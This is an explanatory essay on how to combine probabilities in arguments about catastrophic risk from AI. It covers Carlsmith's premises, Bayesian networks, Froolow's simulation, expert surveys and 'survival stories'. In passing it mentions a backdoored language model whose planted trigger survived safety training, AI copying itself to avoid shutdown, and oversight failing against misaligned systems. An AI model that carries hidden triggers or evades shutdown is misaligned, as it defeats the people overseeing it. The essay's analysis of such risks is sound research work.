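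Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in a million. If beta is 10 percent, meaning that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, that cause alone disables both pumps one time in 10,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million, so the chance that both pumps fail is about 100 times the independent figure. Adding a third pump would reduce the independent figure to one in a billion, but the chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 10,000 because the shared cause would disable the third pump too.

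In this example, beta is nearly the same as a conditional credence. Once an engineer learns that the first pump has failed, the chance that the second has also failed is about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a pump the engineer knows nothing about. Multiplying 0.1 percent by 10 percent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both have failed, so an engineer who conditions correctly does not need a separate correction for common causes.

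The link makes a hundredfold difference for the pumps but only about a threefold difference in the alignment example, because pump failures are so rare. A credence of 0.1 percent can rise a hundredfold, but a credence of 40 percent cannot rise above 100 percent. Forgetting to condition can therefore cause a larger proportional error for someone who thinks the premises are improbable, as some of the superforecasters did.

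When the NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, finds a lapse that could have affected every copy of some equipment, it changes the probability of a common-cause failure in its calculations. It says this change often accounts for a substantial part of the risk the lapse poses. Engineers can base such numbers on decades of records from many reactors. No such records exist for the premises about AI, so a person has to supply the equivalent of beta by judgement.

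### Making the factor a premise

Carlsmith advises making the shared factor a premise. In the invented example, this means adding "alignment is hard" at 33 percent, then giving premises 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 90, 80 and 42.5 percent. The product of the four is 10.2 percent. The worlds where alignment is easy add the remaining 0.2 points. Leaving them out changes the estimate little here only because catastrophe is so rare if alignment is easy.

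A person who does this judges each premise twice, once supposing that alignment is hard and once supposing that it is easy, and then calculates the update. They don't have to work out what premise 3 implies about alignment before judging premise 4. This helps because people tend to update too little when they do it in their heads.

Conditioning the premises on a shared factor requires more judgements. The example needs seven credences instead of three: one for the factor and two for each premise. If the person also includes the speed of capability growth and the competence of governments as yes-or-no factors, there are eight combinations of the three factors. The three premises then need eight credences each, or 24 in total, and the factors need three more even if they are independent of one another.

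The person must also define "hard", which is the weakest part of the approach. If the word covers both a problem that takes a few extra years and one that nobody can solve this century, the truth of premise 3 will still be evidence about which of the two it is. The premises will then be linked within the "hard" case, and multiplying their credences there will make the total too low again. Dividing difficulty into five levels would reduce this error but require 19 credences.

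Some links between premises may not fit into a list of factors. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith gives the example of a chief executive who describes a very specific plan for a company's success. The steps are linked partly because the executive can push for them to happen and may have known to choose feasible ones. Carlsmith thinks it takes a kind of taste to find premises that capture such links without adding steps that the argument does not need.

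### The Analytica model

In 2023, a group of modellers rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing calculations as diagrams and running them with uncertain inputs. Users set the six conditional credences with sliders, and the model multiplies them. Users can also replace each credence with a range of values, based on how much Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed. The program then randomly draws a value for each premise, multiplies the six, and repeats this many times.

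The draws are independent. The modellers acknowledge that the estimates are probably linked, but their model has no term for this. They explain the effect with an equation that holds for any two uncertain quantities:

average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much x and y rise and fall together. When x and y are drawn independently, it is zero, and the average product is the same as if each were fixed at its average.

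A critic might argue for adding a positive covariance because hard alignment would raise the credences in premises 3, 4 and 5 together. Whether that is right depends on the kind of credences users enter in the sliders. If they enter unconditional credences, multiplying them leaves out the dependence between the premises, and the covariances account for it. In the invented example, the average of the products for premises 3 and 4 is 26 percent and the product of their averages is 16 percent, so the covariance is 10 percentage points.

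Carlsmith's 65 percent for premise 4 is already meant to be conditional on premise 3. Suppose a modeller instead treats his 40, 65 and 40 percent for premises 3 to 5 as averages over the original one-third chance that alignment is hard. The modeller might choose 90, 95 and 80 percent if alignment is hard and 15, 50 and 20 percent if it is easy. These average to Carlsmith's figures, but the total is 11.8 percent, more than double his. If his credences were properly conditional, this method counts the link between the premises twice. Adding some covariance would be justified only to the extent that he had updated too little on the earlier premises.

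The independent draws cause a different problem when the ranges come from the reviewers. One draw can combine an optimist's credence in premise 3 with a pessimist's in premise 5, although reviewers who gave a high credence to one usually gave a high credence to the other. The model has a second setting that avoids this by calculating a separate total from each reviewer's own six credences.

Many sceptics have no specific objection to any premise but distrust long, abstract arguments about the future. Someone who lowered all six credences for this reason would count the same doubt six times. The Analytica model lets users account for this shared factor separately. They can give weight to "outside views", such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, and combine them once with the total from the premises. They must also judge how much weight this general doubt deserves against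 the argument itself.

People who discussed the model at a workshop found the conditions hard to apply. Premise 3 can be true even if some careful developers have safe systems and use them for defence. To judge premise 4, participants had to average over worlds with such defenders, worlds where earlier accidents had led to a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appeared too suddenly for any response. Several suggested splitting premise 3 into two claims, one about the chance that somebody builds misaligned systems and one about the difficulty of building aligned ones. That would be a step towards making alignment difficulty a premise.

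### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain claim and arrows run from some claims to others that depend on them. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives "AI is misaligned" and "Safeguards fail" as examples of nodes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each scenario for an AI-assisted attack as a Bayesian network.

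The invented example is a small Bayesian network in which a node for alignment difficulty has arrows to premises 3, 4 and 5. Carlsmith's own argument can also be drawn as one, with an arrow from every premise to each later one. A complete set of probability tables for its six premises would have 63 entries. Carlsmith needs only six of them, because the product depends only on the rows where all the earlier premises are true. The chain rule therefore allows for every possible link with only six credences, but each is hard to judge because it has to summarise everything that the earlier premises imply.

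If a network has no arrow between two nodes, it treats them as independent once the nodes pointing to each are known. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. A calculation that treats these as independent obstacles for an attacker will understate the danger, just as the unconditional product does.

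Modelling the links requires many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten possible pairwise links and ten parameters have 45. By the same count, Carlsmith's six premises have 15. The table of conditional credences for a claim can double in size with each yes-or-no claim it depends on, so a claim that depends on ten others can need 1,024 rows. Because there is little data to fill in these tables, the extra numbers are mostly guesses, and their uncertainty may be greater than the error the modeller was trying to remove.

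Ordinary Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, such as the one in the argument about warning shots, where accidents lead to regulation and regulation changes the chance of further accidents. A modeller can represent this loop by giving each node a copy for each time period, but the number of tables then grows with the number of periods.

For processes with several stages, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests a simpler tool, a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the step before. In the invented example, premise 5 would depend on premise 4 but not on premise 3. Someone who learns only that premise 4 is true should have a credence of 67 percent in hard alignment, and so 31.7 percent in premise 5, instead of the correct 40 percent. The total would fall from 5.1 to 4.1 percent. The chain captures most of the link between the premises but loses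 the evidence about alignment that premise 3 provides.

The same work mentions copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions with a chosen strength of association. A modeller can use them to keep each premise's unconditional credence fixed while varying how strongly the premises are linked. This requires few extra numbers, but the strength of association is as hard to estimate as a conditional credence, and people are less used to thinking about it.

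Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement among the workshop's participants that the field should use several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. If the models give similar answers, we can be more confident in them. If they differ, the modeller learns which assumption matters. This does not justify averaging a model that includes a known link with one that omits it, so the midpoint between 1.6 and 5.1 percent in the invented example is wrong.

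### A tree of exclusive worlds

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects, took a different approach. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents the team's online tree, which divides the future into cases that cannot overlap. The first split is between worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely and worlds where it doesn't. The worlds where it does are then split by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. If it comes from one, the last two splits depend on whether that system has an internal model of the catastrophe and whether it expects to cause one.

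Users enter their credence in each branch and the probability of catastrophe given that branch. The tree multiplies the two for each branch and adds the results. This is the shared-factor formula with a single outcome in place of several premises. Because users don't multiply premises together, they can't get the total wrong by overlooking a link between premises. But they estimate the probability of catastrophe within each branch directly, so they lose the check that separate premises provide.

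The choice of factor that divides the worlds matters. Commenters on the post objected that the tree has no branches for the speed of AI development or the difficulty of alignment, which they thought far more important than what the AI system expects. Herrington's team wanted a structure that people with any outlook could accept, and a split on alignment difficulty would be harder to define in neutral terms. Without that split, the probability of catastrophe implicitly includes alignment difficulty on nearly every branch where AI adds to the danger, so a user who reads good news about alignment has to lower each of these probabilities by hand.

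The tree also calculates how much the total would change if the user revised one number and left the rest alone. Suppose a user gives 60 percent to worlds where AI adds to the danger, splits that equally between worlds with one dominant system and worlds with several, and puts the risk at 20 percent in each. Lowering one of the two risks to 10 percent takes 3 percentage points off the total. If the user lowered it because alignment looks easier, the other risk should fall too, and the total should drop by closer to 6 points.

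Users can enter ranges instead of single numbers, and the website combines them in one of two ways. The "worst case" setting moves all the numbers to their highest or lowest values together, which is roughly what happens if one shared factor drives all of them. The "independent" setting draws each number at random, so high and low values partly cancel. With two equally likely branches and a range of 30 to 70 percent for each, the worst-case setting gives a total of 30 to 70 percent, and the independent setting gives about 36 to 64 percent. Herrington generally recommends the independent setting. The worst-case setting is more accurate for a user whose doubts are mostly about alignment difficulty, because an error about alignment in one branch would probably recur in the others.

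## When the total splits into a high and a low answer

In the invented example, the total for Carlsmith's whole argument is 5.1 percent, but the person who holds those credences should not expect to go on believing that figure. If they learned that alignment is hard, they would multiply 30.6 percent by their credences for premises 1, 2 and 6 and get a total of 15 percent. If they learned that alignment is easy, the same calculation would give 0.15 percent. (This assumes that alignment difficulty has no bearing on those three premises.)

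Someone who thinks alignment difficulty has nothing to do with the premises could give the same credences, but news about alignment would leave their total at 5.1 percent. A reader therefore can't tell from the total alone which of the two people gave it.

### What a distribution of totals describes

The difference is hard to show with a graph of how likely each possible total is, because a total is already a credence. It is unclear what it would mean to have a 33 percent credence that one's credence is 15 percent. Carlsmith is wary of such statements. In a footnote about how to define an existential catastrophe, he suggests replacing them with predictions about oneself, such as a 50 percent credence that after thinking for six months one would be more than 90 percent sure of something.

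The total given the factor is the overall risk a person would state after learning the value of the shared factor. The weight on each total is the person's present credence in the corresponding value. In the example, the graph has a third of its weight at 15 percent and two thirds at 0.15 percent. The weighted average of the two must equal the present total of 5.1 percent.

The graph therefore depends on what one imagines learning. Someone who learns nothing keeps a single spike at 5.1 percent, while someone who learns whether the catastrophe happens ends up at 0 or 100 percent. Everyone who isn't already certain therefore has a bimodal distribution, one with two separate peaks, with respect to that fact, but this split isn't useful because nobody can learn the answer in time to act on it. A split is worth reporting when it depends on something people might find out, at least roughly, before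 they have to act.

### Whether linked premises produce two peaks

The hard/easy example has two peaks because it allows only two kinds of world. Most shared factors can take many values, and linking premises through such a factor doesn't have to produce a second peak.

Suppose three premises have the same unknown probability, θ, and are independent for anyone who knows θ. A person with no idea what θ is might treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Their unconditional credence in each premise is then 50 percent, and multiplying the three credences gives 12.5 percent. The correct total is the average of θ³, which is 25 percent. The chain rule gives the same total, because the person's credence should be 1/2 in the first premise, 2/3 in the second if the first is true, and 3/4 in the third if the first two are true, and 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

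The link also widens the spread of the total. Its standard deviation would be 15 percentage points if each premise had its own separate unknown probability, and it is 28 with one shared θ. But the distribution still has only one peak, at zero. The chance of a total below 10 percent is 46 percent, because that happens whenever θ is below 46 percent. The chance of a total between 10 and 20 percent is 12 percent, and it keeps falling with each further ten-point range, down to 3.5 percent for totals above 90 percent.

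A person usually has some idea of the probability θ, often represented as a bell curve over its log-odds, L = ln(θ / (1 − θ)). On this scale, 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes 1 and 88 percent becomes 2. If the curve has mean μ and variance σ², L has about a two-thirds chance of lying within σ of μ.

For n premises that share θ, the total is T = θⁿ. To draw the distribution of T on a percentage axis, one divides the height of the bell curve at L by the rate at which T changes with L, because a stretch of the curve that covers more percentage points must be lower. That rate is nθⁿ(1 − θ). The logarithm of the height on the new axis is then, apart from a constant:

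−(L − μ)² / (2σ²) − n ln θ − ln(1 − θ)

At a peak or a dip the slope of this expression is zero. Since ln θ changes with L at the rate 1 − θ, and ln(1 − θ) at the rate −θ, that happens where:

L − μ = σ² × [(n + 1)θ − n]

Plotted against L, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at θ = 50 percent, where its slope is σ²(n + 1)/4. If the line crosses the curve once, the distribution has one peak. Two peaks with a dip between them need three crossings, which are possible only if the curve is steeper than the line somewhere. Two peaks therefore require a variance σ² greater than 4/(n + 1).

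For a single premise with a median of 50 percent, the line crosses the curve where the curve is steepest, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Its distribution has two peaks if σ² is greater than 2 and one otherwise. A variance of 2 is already a lot of uncertainty, with about a one-third chance that θ is below 20 or above 80 percent.

For three linked premises, the variance threshold for two peaks falls to 1. But if the variance is only just above 1, the median of θ must be close to 73 percent, because the line has to cross the curve near its steepest point. If the median is 50 percent, close to the typical size of Carlsmith's credences for premises 3 to 5, the variance has to exceed about 3.6. The person must then think there is a one-third chance that θ is below 13 or above 87 percent.

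With a variance of 4 and a median of 50 percent, the total for three premises has peaks at practically zero and at 92 percent, with a dip at 65 percent. The low peak is much larger. The total has a 47 percent chance of being below 10 percent and a 17 percent chance of being above the dip.

The number of peaks also depends on the axis. A single premise with a bell curve on the log-odds scale has one peak on that scale however large the variance is, but the same beliefs have two peaks on a percentage axis once the variance is above 2. The axis can also move a peak. In the example where every value of θ is equally likely, the total has its peak at zero on a percentage axis, at 25 percent on a log-odds axis and at 100 percent on a logarithmic axis. The chance that the total is below a given threshold is the same on every axis, so it is safer to report than the number of peaks.

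The hard/easy example keeps its two peaks on any axis because it treats "hard" and "easy" as exact values, and two separate points stay separate however the scale is stretched. If each covers a range of difficulties instead, each peak becomes a hump, and the humps can merge. Two bell curves of equal width add up to a curve with two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and curves of unequal weight need a larger gap.

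On the log-odds scale, 15 percent and 0.15 percent are 4.8 units apart. If each hump has a standard deviation of 1, the total under "hard" usually falls between 6 and 33 percent, and there are clearly two peaks. If the standard deviation is 2, the total usually falls between 2 and 57 percent under "hard" and between 0.02 and 1 percent under "easy", and there is only one peak. A person who gives two answers therefore needs a factor that is nearly two-valued, or very great uncertainty about a factor that isn't. Links between premises widen the spread whether or not there are two peaks.

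### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith got the 1 to 40 percent range for his own total by entering low and then high estimates for all the premises. He attaches no credence to either end, so the range is not a distribution in the sense above. Like the "worst case" setting of Herrington's tree, this method moves every number together, so the range is about as wide as his uncertainty about the separate premises allows.

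He also tried drawing the credences at random from ranges, which narrowed the result "a bit", but he warns that this sampling "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". If the logarithms of the six credences follow bell curves and contribute equally to the range, independent draws shrink a 40-fold range to about 4.5-fold. If one premise accounts for most of the range, the draws hardly narrow it. For someone whose doubts are largely about alignment, the correct width would lie between 4.5-fold and 40-fold, because premises 3 to 5 would move together and the others would not.

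Carlsmith mentions a second range, from 1 to 10 percent, within which his central estimate moves with his mood and the considerations on his mind. No discovery about AI would settle this variation, because it comes from his own state of mind, but averaging his estimates from several days might be a sensible way to reduce it. If someone's total instead moves between 15 and 0.15 percent because they keep changing their mind about alignment, they could use better evidence about alignment to decide which figure to keep. Carlsmith treats the instability of his own estimate as a reason not to put much weight on his numbers, and adds that one might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying.

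### Froolow's simulation

The best-known attempt to replace the single total with a distribution is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who posts online as Froolow. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if AGI is developed and considered an argument for 3 percent a major change. The essay's headline figure was 1.6 percent.

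The essay adapts Carlsmith's steps to the fund's question, which had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI is developed. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Their typical answers for the six steps ranged from 57 to 97 percent and multiplied to 18.7 percent. When asked directly for the total, their typical answer was 23.2 percent.

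Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiplied the six. A little over half of the simulated totals were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Froolow concludes that people probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, and that a few possible worlds with much higher risk pull the average up.

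The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has found aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50 percent chance of none. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether there are any aliens at all. But an AI catastrophe can happen at most once, so the average number of catastrophes equals the probability of one, and the average isn't misleading in this way.

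This matters for the figure of 1.6 percent, which is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each simulated total into odds, averaging the logarithms and converting the result back. A commenter on the essay gave an example that shows why this is the wrong average for a bet. A player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is biased to land heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, with each bias equally likely, so the chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. The ordinary average is 25 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is about 9 percent. Over many such games the player would win a quarter of the time, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking, although it would look like a bad bet at 9 percent.

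The simulation's output rules out 1.6 percent as a credence, because if 5 percent of worlds have a risk of at least 50 percent, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total. The ordinary average of the 5,000 totals was 9.65 percent.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. Commenters pointed to two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the ordinary average. Froolow prefers it only weakly and considers the shape of the distribution the main result.

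The shape depends on the second problem, which is that the simulation treats the steps as independent. One commenter imagined a survey with two respondents, one who gives 10 percent to each of six steps and one who gives 99 percent to each. The first one's total is one in a million and the second one's is 94 percent. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should have a total of 47 percent, with one peak near zero and one near 94. But the simulation draws each step separately, so nearly every draw would mix the two people's answers into a view that neither holds. In 63 of every 64 draws, at least one answer would be 10 percent, which caps the total at 10 percent. The average would fall to 2.6 percent, and only one draw in 64 would land near 94 percent.

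Froolow agrees that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, but found only modest correlations among the 42 respondents' answers, mostly involving the alignment step. At another commenter's suggestion, Froolow compared the simulation with a simpler calculation that keeps each person's six answers together. The ordinary average of the respondents' own totals was 17.3 percent, against 9.65 percent in the simulation, so mixing answers from different people cut the average risk estimate by almost half. It lowered the geometric mean of odds less, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

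A few extreme answers also had a large effect. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7 percent, and very low totals became much rarer. Totals still leaned towards the low end, so that part of the essay's conclusion holds. They lean low because a low answer to any one of the six steps is enough to make the product low.

### One person's split and a split among people

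Even with each person's answers kept together, Froolow's distribution describes disagreement between respondents. One person should adopt it as their own view only if they think any of the 42 respondents might be right and have no idea which. Some respondents told Froolow that their own answers were bimodal, but they could enter only a single number, so the survey didn't record the split.

Most surveys lose the same information. If a third of respondents answer 15 percent and two thirds answer 0.15 percent, each sure whether alignment is hard or easy, a graph of the answers has two peaks even though no individual's view is split. If every respondent instead holds the credences of the hard/easy example, they all answer 5.1 percent, and the graph has a single peak that hides the split in each person's view.

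Surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. A mean three times the median shows that some answers are far above the rest, but that could come from either two separate groups of answers or a single peak near zero with a long tail. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question, so the results depend heavily on who is surveyed.

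A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk comes closer to showing two peaks. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The most common answers were in the twenties, and a second cluster was at 50 percent and above, with nine people at 70 percent or higher. Some of that cluster may come from a preference for round numbers such as 50. The attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, so people with similar expectations can give different probabilities.

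The claim that experts form two camps often comes from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Field found that people who expect future AI systems to be tools without goals also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can simply switch off a badly behaved system. Others expect AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes these groups as two polarised camps, one that considers doom unlikely and one that gives it a high probability.

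That goes beyond the data. Field asked people how far they agreed with statements on a five-point scale and did not collect risk estimates. Correlated beliefs are also compatible with a smooth spread of people between the two outlooks, just as height and shoe size are correlated without dividing people into two types. Answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. It would be 1.41 if equal numbers of people chose each point on the scale and 2 if half chose each end, so the experts were not massed at the extremes. The standard deviation does not rule out clusters at "agree" and "disagree".

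The clearest gap between two groups comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project that recruited people because they disagreed. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's from 25 to 20 percent. Because the institute chose people from both ends, the gap is weak evidence of how common such views are.

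The project shows how little either side expected to learn by 2030. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by then and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. Each person's distribution was fairly narrow with respect to the factors they could name, while the distribution across people had two distant clusters. The gap was smaller when the question covered a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median of 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent in the concerned group.

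Finding out whether one person's view is split requires asking that person for the total given the factor. The institute has since done this for the speed of AI progress. It gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years.

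| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median experts' totals given a shared factor, the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

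*Introducing LEAP* reports that in the panel's earlier forecasts, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent. That leaves about half for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4 and 8 percent, and the rapid scenario accounts for between 30 and 60 percent of it. This calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages from a different survey.

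The speed of progress changes the median expert's total fivefold, far less than the hundredfold change that alignment difficulty makes in the invented example. This and the in-between scenario suggest a broad spread with no obvious second peak. A question about alignment might give a wider spread, but the survey's scenarios differed only in how fast AI progressed.

Asking each person for a range as well as a probability would not show whether their view is split. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question about extinction, with each giving a probability and a 90 percent interval. Such an interval is ambiguous in the same way as a credence about a credence. It could describe how the probability would change with news about alignment, how much it would vary if the question were asked again, or how much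 other people disagree.

### When the split matters for a decision

Someone needs only the average probability if they must choose once, cannot learn more first, and face options that differ only in the risk of catastrophe and a fixed cost. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. A planner who had to answer today would treat a probability known to be 5.1 percent the same as a mixture of 15 and 0.15 percent with that average.

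The split matters when the planner can learn something before choosing. Suppose that a long pause in AI development would remove the risk entirely, but that the planner considers the pause as bad as a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The average risk is 5.1 percent, so the planner would not pause. If the planner could first find out whether alignment is hard, they would pause in the hard case and continue in the easy one. The expected loss would then be 1/3 × 6% + 2/3 × 0.15%, or 2.1 percent. This is 3 percentage points lower than without the information, a reduction of more than half. The same information would be worth nothing to the person who thinks alignment difficulty makes no difference to the premises.

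Imperfect information also helps. Suppose that a research programme gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy. If it reports that alignment is hard, the planner's total rises to 10 percent and they pause. If it reports that alignment is easy, the total falls to 1.8 percent and they carry on. The expected loss is then about 3.5 percent, so the imperfect answer captures about half of the benefit of a perfect one. Froolow similarly recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk and prepare a separate strategy for each.

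A split can also change how much good an effort does, even if nobody will learn the factor. A commenter on Froolow's essay compared a risk known to be 50 percent with an even chance that the risk is 1 percent or 99 percent. The average risk is 50 percent in both cases. Suppose a given amount of safety work improves the odds of survival by the same proportion whatever the starting risk, p. The change in risk is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and about 0.01 at 1 or 99 percent, so the same work would reduce the risk about 25 times as much in the first case.

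This argument assumes that the work cannot change which of the two worlds people are in. Another commenter objected that a distribution of survey answers does not show whether the factor separating the two worlds is fixed. People may be unable to change the intrinsic difficulty of alignment, but whether only careful companies can build the most capable systems depends partly on law. If a split between 1 and 99 percent came from a factor that people can change, moving the world from the dangerous case to the safe one would remove almost all the risk, and the gap between the peaks would be a reason to do that work.

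## Multiplying the ways humanity could survive

Carlsmith and the people who adapted his argument multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, all of which have to happen. Other writers list safeguards, any one of which would be enough to save humanity, estimate how likely each is to fail, and multiply those probabilities to get the probability that all of them fail. The chain rule applies here too, so each probability of failure has to be conditional on the failure of the safeguards already counted.

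Multiplying unconditional chances of failure usually makes the risk look too low, because the same problem can defeat several safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for keeping AI safe, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail is one in ten billion. If each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single technique.

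Dung and Mai then checked seven real alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers who won't accept the drawbacks of a safe method. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions would defeat several techniques at once. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a language model misbehave, and three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove it. Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable.

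### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the method to the whole future of humanity. These three philosophers start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way for one of the premises to be false. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
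- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They look ahead a few thousand years, so their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070. They also define catastrophe differently. Humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population collapses for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. Having an AI run the government would not count as a catastrophe if it left people free in their private lives.

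Cappelen and colleagues find serious difficulties with all four stories. Large amounts of money and talent are going into AI research, which makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would need the agreement of rivals who each gain by continuing. Alignment has to overcome competition for scarce resources and for control. Even harmless AI might not end the danger, because if a system flew off into space, the laboratories would try to build one they could use. Oversight would have to be almost perfect for thousands of years, but it depends on fallible people and on shutdown switches that can break.

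To turn the stories into a number, they imagine four coins, each of which may be biased. Humanity survives if the first lands heads. If it lands tails, humanity flips the second, and so on. If all four land tails, humanity is destroyed. The table gives some of their examples. Each percentage is the chance that a story comes true if the ones to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
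|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, which the pessimist puts at 34 percent and the strong optimist at 99.99 percent. They also consider someone who gives each story a probability between 5 and 25 percent. They put this person's risk of destruction between 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.

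They consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Their simplest argument is that someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80 percent chance leaves at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk under 5 percent, this person must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would then succeed. The arithmetic is sound, but someone who is more than 95 percent sure of a plateau can stay under 5 percent without any view on alignment or oversight.

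### Layers that depend on one another

Cappelen and colleagues first say that the difficulties facing each survival story are independent of those facing the others. They later concede some overlap, since an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks such dependencies make destruction more likely than the moderate optimist's estimate of 6.25 percent.

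He compares their four layers with the measures against Covid. Governments closed borders, households limited shopping trips, and individuals washed their hands. Handwashing works whether or not the border is open. Oversight is different because the best way to control powerful AI will probably be to use other AI, which helps only if that AI is aligned.

Grossi therefore divides the methods of oversight into those that rely on aligned AI and those that don't. Someone with no information might give oversight a 50 percent chance of success and split it equally between the two kinds. If alignment fails, the first kind fails too, which leaves a 25 percent chance. The probability of destruction rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4 percent. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on powerful AI, which must already have failed if there was no cultural plateau. With the 50 percent split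 three ways, only a third of it remains, and the probability of destruction rises to 10.4 percent.

His conclusion holds for anyone who gave oversight an unconditional 50 percent. But Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely oversight is to succeed if the other three stories have failed. A reader who answers 50 percent with that condition in mind has already allowed for the link between the stories, so the estimate needs no correction.

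The size of the increase is also uncertain because it depends on dividing the methods equally. If only a tenth of the chance of oversight relied on aligned AI, the total would be 6.9 percent. Grossi also assumes that aligned AI would guarantee oversight. If so, and if alignment has a 50 percent chance, aligned AI accounts for the whole 50 percent chance of oversight. Oversight would then never occur when alignment fails, and the total should be 12.5 percent.

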